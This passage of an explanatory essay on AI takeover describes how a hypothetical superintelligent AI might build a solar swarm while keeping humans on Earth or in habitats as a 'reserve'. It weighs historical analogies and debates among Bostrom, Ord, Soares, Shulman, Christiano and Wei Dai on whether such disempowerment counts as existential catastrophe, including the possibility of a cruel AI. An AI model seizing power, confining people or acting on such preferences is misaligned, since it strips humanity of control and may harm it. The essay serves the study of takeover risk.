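The sky might still look ordinary from Earth after the AI built a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, provided that it left a gap for sunlight and shielded the planet from the heat. The collectors would be at about 360°C, too cool to glow visibly, since objects start to glow red at roughly 500°C. By day, the bright sky would hide the dark disc around the Sun. After sunset, people near the equator would see a starless patch of sky, which would set within about an hour and a half. The midnight constellations would look the same as now, but Mercury and perhaps other planets would be missing.

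AI 2027 describes a much smaller swarm. By 2035 its AI has launched trillions of tons of material, which circles the Sun as rings of satellites. Even if the AI made several trillion tons into the lightest collectors known to be possible, they would catch only about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's light, and nobody on Earth would feel the difference. But if the collectors scattered even a few percent of the light that hit them, the rings might be visible as a bright band after dusk.

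Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would change the night far more. The solar panels in Peters's partial sphere would cover 22 percent of the sky in every direction, with their sunlit sides facing Earth. If they scattered 5 percent of the light that reached them, they would make midnight about as bright as an office and hide the stars. Many plants and animals time their flowering or breeding by the length of the night, so the added light could disrupt ecosystems even if the temperature stayed the same.

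Seasons come from the tilt of Earth's axis, and a gap that let in normal sunlight would leave them unchanged. Lighting Earth with lamps could change them. The relay in Harry's design is 60 degrees ahead of or behind Earth, so the seasons would shift by a sixth of a year. With the relay ahead, midsummer in the northern hemisphere would fall in late August instead of June. Noon would move by four hours, though people could reset their clocks.

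### The Lakota and the Sentinelese

Stronger societies have sometimes reserved land for people they had conquered or chosen not to conquer. In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the western half of what is now South Dakota for the Lakota and other Sioux, and promised to take none of it without the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. By then the Lakota depended on government rations, largely because hunters had destroyed most of the bison. In 1876 Congress refused to pay for more food until the Lakota gave up the hills. It took the hills the next year, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1889 it took another nine million acres (about 36,000 square kilometres) and divided the rest into smaller reservations.

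The Lakota needed a pass from a government agent to leave their reservations. In December 1890, at Wounded Knee, soldiers killed between 150 and 300 Lakota who had left one reservation for another. Reservation life has had lasting effects on health. In 2014, life expectancy in Oglala Lakota County, which lies within the Pine Ridge reservation, was 66.8 years, about 12 years below the national average.

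This history is a warning about supplied reserves in particular, because the government used food to force the Lakota to give up land. It also suggests that a promise is weakest when the stronger side discovers a new use for what it has promised to leave alone. The comparison overstates the danger in one way and understates it in another. American settlers badly wanted gold and farmland, while an AI with most of its industry in space would gain almost nothing by taking Earth. But people on a reserve would have no court to go to except the AI, whereas the Lakota could find allies among the people who had conquered them. The Lakota became American citizens, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

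North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, is more like a reserve whose keeper leaves it alone. Probably between 50 and 200 people live on its 60 square kilometres. India maintains the arrangement with little more than a law against approaching the island and some patrols. The islanders attack most people who try to approach, and India did not prosecute them for killing an American missionary in 2018.

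The history of the Great Andamanese, neighbours of the Sentinelese, suggests why isolation can be better than contact. There were perhaps 3,500 Great Andamanese in the 1790s, when Europeans first arrived. Disease, alcohol, colonial warfare and the loss of their land killed most of them. In 1949 the authorities forced the survivors to move to a reservation on a tiny island, and by 2020 there were only 59. The Sentinelese avoided this, but they also go without modern medicine. After the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake lifted the reefs around their island out of the sea, they coped without outside help and shot arrows at the helicopter that came to check on them.

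The Sentinelese defend their own isolation, whereas people on a reserve would remember being free to go anywhere. More importantly, the Sentinelese can't build anything that would threaten India, so India can protect them without watching what they do. An AI could hardly leave people unwatched if they had already built one superintelligence.

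## Whether a reserve would still be a catastrophe

People who agree about what would happen on a reserve can still disagree about how bad it would be. Those who care mainly about the people now alive will judge it by whether those people survive and how well they live. But even a comfortable reserve would be an almost total loss to someone who cares about everything humanity might have done in the rest of the universe.

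### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out too early, or cause permanent and "drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is an event that does either of these. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the two definitions essentially equivalent. Under either definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

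By Bostrom's estimates, a reserve would preserve very little on this view. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, they would live about 10^18 years in total. His lower bound for biological humans spread across the accessible universe is 10^34 years of life. Even with eight billion people, a reserve covering the whole Earth would therefore keep less than one part in 10^15 of the life that was possible.

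Bostrom also quotes an older argument, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that leads to a different conclusion. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. People on a lasting reserve would still have that billion years, so Parfit's argument gives a reason to value a reserve highly. A reserve looks almost as bad as extinction only if the loss of the other stars is counted too.

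The loss also has to be permanent. Bostrom regards a delay of several million years as brief, and at Ord's rate a million years of confinement would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable universe out of range. But an AI that kept people on a reserve would usually be taking the rest for itself in the meantime. A slight chance that the AI would relent makes little difference. Greaves counts a world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if people have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it, because the expected loss is so large.

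The table applies Bostrom's definition to each kind of reserve, assuming that the AI does nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe. The last column assumes that nearly everyone survives the takeover and that the AI treats them decently.

| Reserve | By Bostrom's definition | To someone who cares mainly about people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Closed habitats | A catastrophe, close to his own example of a miserable remnant in a wrecked ecosystem | Very bad, though probably better than death |
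| Part of Earth | A catastrophe, because progress stops for good | A great loss of homes and freedom |
| The whole Earth | The same | Possibly better than today, if the AI shares its medicine |
| The solar system | Still a catastrophe, with one star left out of at least 10^21 | A loss mainly of self-rule |

Bostrom calls a permanent halt to progress "plateauing", and one of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks new technology. He thinks a plateau is less likely to last over longer periods. An AI guarding against rivals would be much harder to outlast than a human regime.

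Ord lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as kinds of existential catastrophe. He describes the dystopia as having "little or no value", which hardly fits a reserve where healthy people raise children and write their own laws. Such a reserve fits his general definition of existential catastrophe better than it fits any of the three kinds.

Some people object to calling such an outcome existential. They say a war is existential for a country if defeat would destroy it, but not if defeat would only stop it from expanding. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection but keeps the word because other researchers use it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states, as the last of its argument's six premises, that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. A poster from Imperial College London gives that premise a probability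 of 95 percent and multiplies all six to get a 5 percent risk by 2070. Lowering the last premise to 50 percent would bring the total below 3 percent.

Whether a reserve would be a catastrophe is less clear under other values. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes a fairer society, scientific knowledge, the arts and the lives of people's grandchildren. Much of that could continue on a living Earth, though less of it could in sealed shelters, and the AI would close off some branches of science in either case.

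### What the AI does with everything else

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include the AI. So a reserve might not be an existential catastrophe under his definition if the AI filled the galaxies with happy minds. Greaves notes that even an AI without feelings could avoid an existential catastrophe by creating great numbers of other beings with good lives. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord doesn't mean to exclude animals or humanity's successors either.

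Soares says in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds had their own sort of fun in ways he could barely understand. But he expects something much bleaker. In one of his parables, an AI burns young alien civilizations along with their stars and uses the energy to stage elaborate puppet shows across the galaxies. Nobody watches the shows, because neither the AI nor anything it has built has experiences.

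Because of that emptiness, Soares cares little about the details of human survival. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he hadn't thought much about what small future humanity might get, if any, and that it "doesn't much matter" compared with securing the rest of the universe for things worth having.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is more hopeful about AIs with aims of their own. He expects them to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, since they learn from human data, and he considers it largely arbitrary to favour human values over theirs. He thinks the universe would not necessarily lose anything of great value if humans lost control of it. But he was proposing to bring AIs into the legal system, and an AI that had seized power would have shown less regard for others than the AIs he had in mind. A conscious AI could also still fill space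 with machines that feel nothing.

### Shulman's objection

Shulman thought Soares's priorities created an honesty problem. He wrote that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die, and many people took Soares to be saying the same. Anyone who said this knowing it was false would be deceiving people into working for a goal they cared less about. Shulman compared this to a climate activist falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

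He argued that a claim this convenient for Soares's cause needed as much checking as an inconvenient one, though he did not accuse Soares of lying. Soares had just admitted that he had not thought deeply about whether people would survive, because it made little difference to what he cared about.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. Based on the thought he had given it, he saw no plausible future for humanity after such a takeover that did not involve something he would call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. But he saw no need to mention every exotic way aliens or simulators might bring people back. He pointed out that most people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

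Shulman thanked Soares for the clarification and said his remaining objections were to the claim itself. That seems the right thing to argue about. Soares may sincerely expect everyone to die, but anyone who finds weak concern or trade plausible can't honestly repeat his warning without qualification.

*Levels of Doom* suggests distinguishing extinction from disempowerment, because "doom" can mean either. A listener who expects people to survive will dismiss arguments about extinction that apply equally to disempowerment. The essay also counts a future as good only if people who want to can grow into far more capable beings, with no permanent limit. Any reserve that bans advanced computing would fail this standard.

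### What people say they value

Soares also disputed Shulman's description of ordinary people. He granted that many would say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their families, but he guessed that "they'd realize on reflection that they were mistaken".

Some evidence is relevant here, though none of it concerns reserves directly. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of Parfit's comparison in which the lesser disaster kills 80 percent of people. Only about a quarter of participants thought the step from that disaster to extinction was larger than the step from no disaster to that disaster. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they described a future far better than the present.

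The first result fits Shulman's claim. The second gives Soares some support, since people changed their answers after only a reminder about the distant future. The third is weaker evidence for Soares, because promising people a wonderful future does more than make them reflect. Participants were comparing extinction with a recovery in which humanity kept its whole future. They might judge a reserve differently, since its residents would survive but never get most of that future back.

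*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, came closer to the question by asking readers for the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options included a thousand people in a space station forever, a surveillance state with rapidly rising welfare, and an AI that gently prevented people from settling space. About 80 percent did not count disempowerment as doom. This is striking on a forum where many people worry about the distant future, but only 21 people answered. The poll's creator disagreed with the majority and considered even the AI that gently prevented space settlement to be doom.

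A much larger survey of AI researchers combined extinction and disempowerment in one question, so its results don't show how likely respondents thought each was. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who thought a reserve likely and extinction impossible could have given the same answer as someone who thought the reverse.

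### Wei Dai's objection

All these comparisons assume that life on a reserve would be better than death. Wei Dai doubts it. He asked Christiano why an AI that could pick up a one-in-a-trillion wish to protect weak creatures couldn't also pick up an equally faint enjoyment of its enemies' suffering, or of arbitrary power over others. Humans have both traits, and satisfying them would take as few resources as kindness would. From a purely selfish point of view, Dai thought he might prefer that the AI kill everyone. He would then take his chances on copies of himself existing elsewhere, though he said he was very confused about how to think about this.

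Christiano replied that he had been arguing only against the idea that AIs would be indifferent to people. He had never claimed that an AI's preferences about people would be good for them, and he found it entirely plausible that those preferences would conflict with what people want. He thought spite was less likely in AIs than in humans, because he could not see how it would help an AI during training. Dai suggested that spite might arise if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or if they tried to teach an AI a sense of justice and produced a desire to punish.

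Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research also raises the possibility that somebody might threaten to harm people to extract something from those who care about them. This is an awkward consequence of the argument that aliens or distant humans would offer something in exchange for our survival, because they might also give in to such threats.

How much the risk matters depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose a good life on a reserve is worth 1, death is worth 0 and a life under a cruel AI is worth −b. If the chance of cruelty is q, being kept alive is better than dying on average when

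(1 − q) − qb > 0, or equivalently q < 1 / (1 + b).

If the bad life is as bad as the good one is good, survival is a better bet than extinction whenever cruelty is less likely than not. If it is a hundred times as bad, the chance of cruelty has to be below 1 percent, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. Dai's objection undermines the assumption that every argument that humans would survive is good news, though it doesn't show that a reserve would probably be cruel.

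Dai also said he didn't want to frighten people with such outcomes, since he didn't know whether they could cope with the idea. He raised it to balance claims that AIs would care a little and therefore keep people alive.

### What to do now

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, it makes little difference to what people should do whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people on average, or whether the chance of extinction is 10 or 90 percent. In any of these cases, he argues, humans lose control and the future is much less good. Christiano calls the chance of billions of deaths "unacceptably high" whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. He thinks society would probably be making a mistake by allowing a takeover even if it killed far fewer people.

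Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion from a more pessimistic forecast. In the online answers to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they extend their comparison with a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave him paralysed from the neck down, and that is hardly a reason to drink it. They want governments to jointly stop the race to superintelligence, and they consider long discussions of unlikely survival scenarios a distraction.

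The agreement does not extend to people who value a reserve highly. The creator of the forum poll gave a 60 percent chance of disempowerment without mass deaths, and thought the AI would probably help to end poverty, factory farming and ageing. He would accept a risk of doom of up to 80 percent if most of it was mild disempowerment and developers paused before superintelligence. The median acceptable risk among the few people who answered that question was 1 percent.

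Dai worried that readers might apply a more selfish version of this reasoning, comparing a 50 percent chance of death with the near-certainty of dying of old age if the world stopped developing AI. A 40-year-old who expects to live 40 more years would gain years on average from a takeover that killed half of all people at once, if the survivors lived more than another 80. Christiano replied that a 50 percent chance of death with no control over the future was still about 70 percent as alarming as a 90 percent chance. The selfish calculation also works only if the AI cures ageing and treats people well, and an AI with only a faint wish for people to survive might not do both.

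Values also affect which safety work looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, the chance of a takeover is 20 percent and people survive half of all takeovers. One project lowers the chance of a takeover to 19 percent. Another leaves it at 20 percent but raises the chance that people survive a takeover to 60 percent, perhaps by giving AIs a little more concern for people.

| Project | Fall in the chance that everyone dies | Fall in the chance of losing most of the universe |
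|---|---|---|
| Fewer takeovers | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| More survivable takeovers | 2 points | None |

Someone who mainly wants people to live should choose the second project. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, favours the first. Greenblatt's advice is therefore sound for anyone deciding whether to worry about a takeover, but less so for someone choosing between these projects. He does see a use for work that saves lives without preventing an eventual takeover, because several rogue AIs might try and fail before one succeeded, and a failed attempt could kill a great many people.
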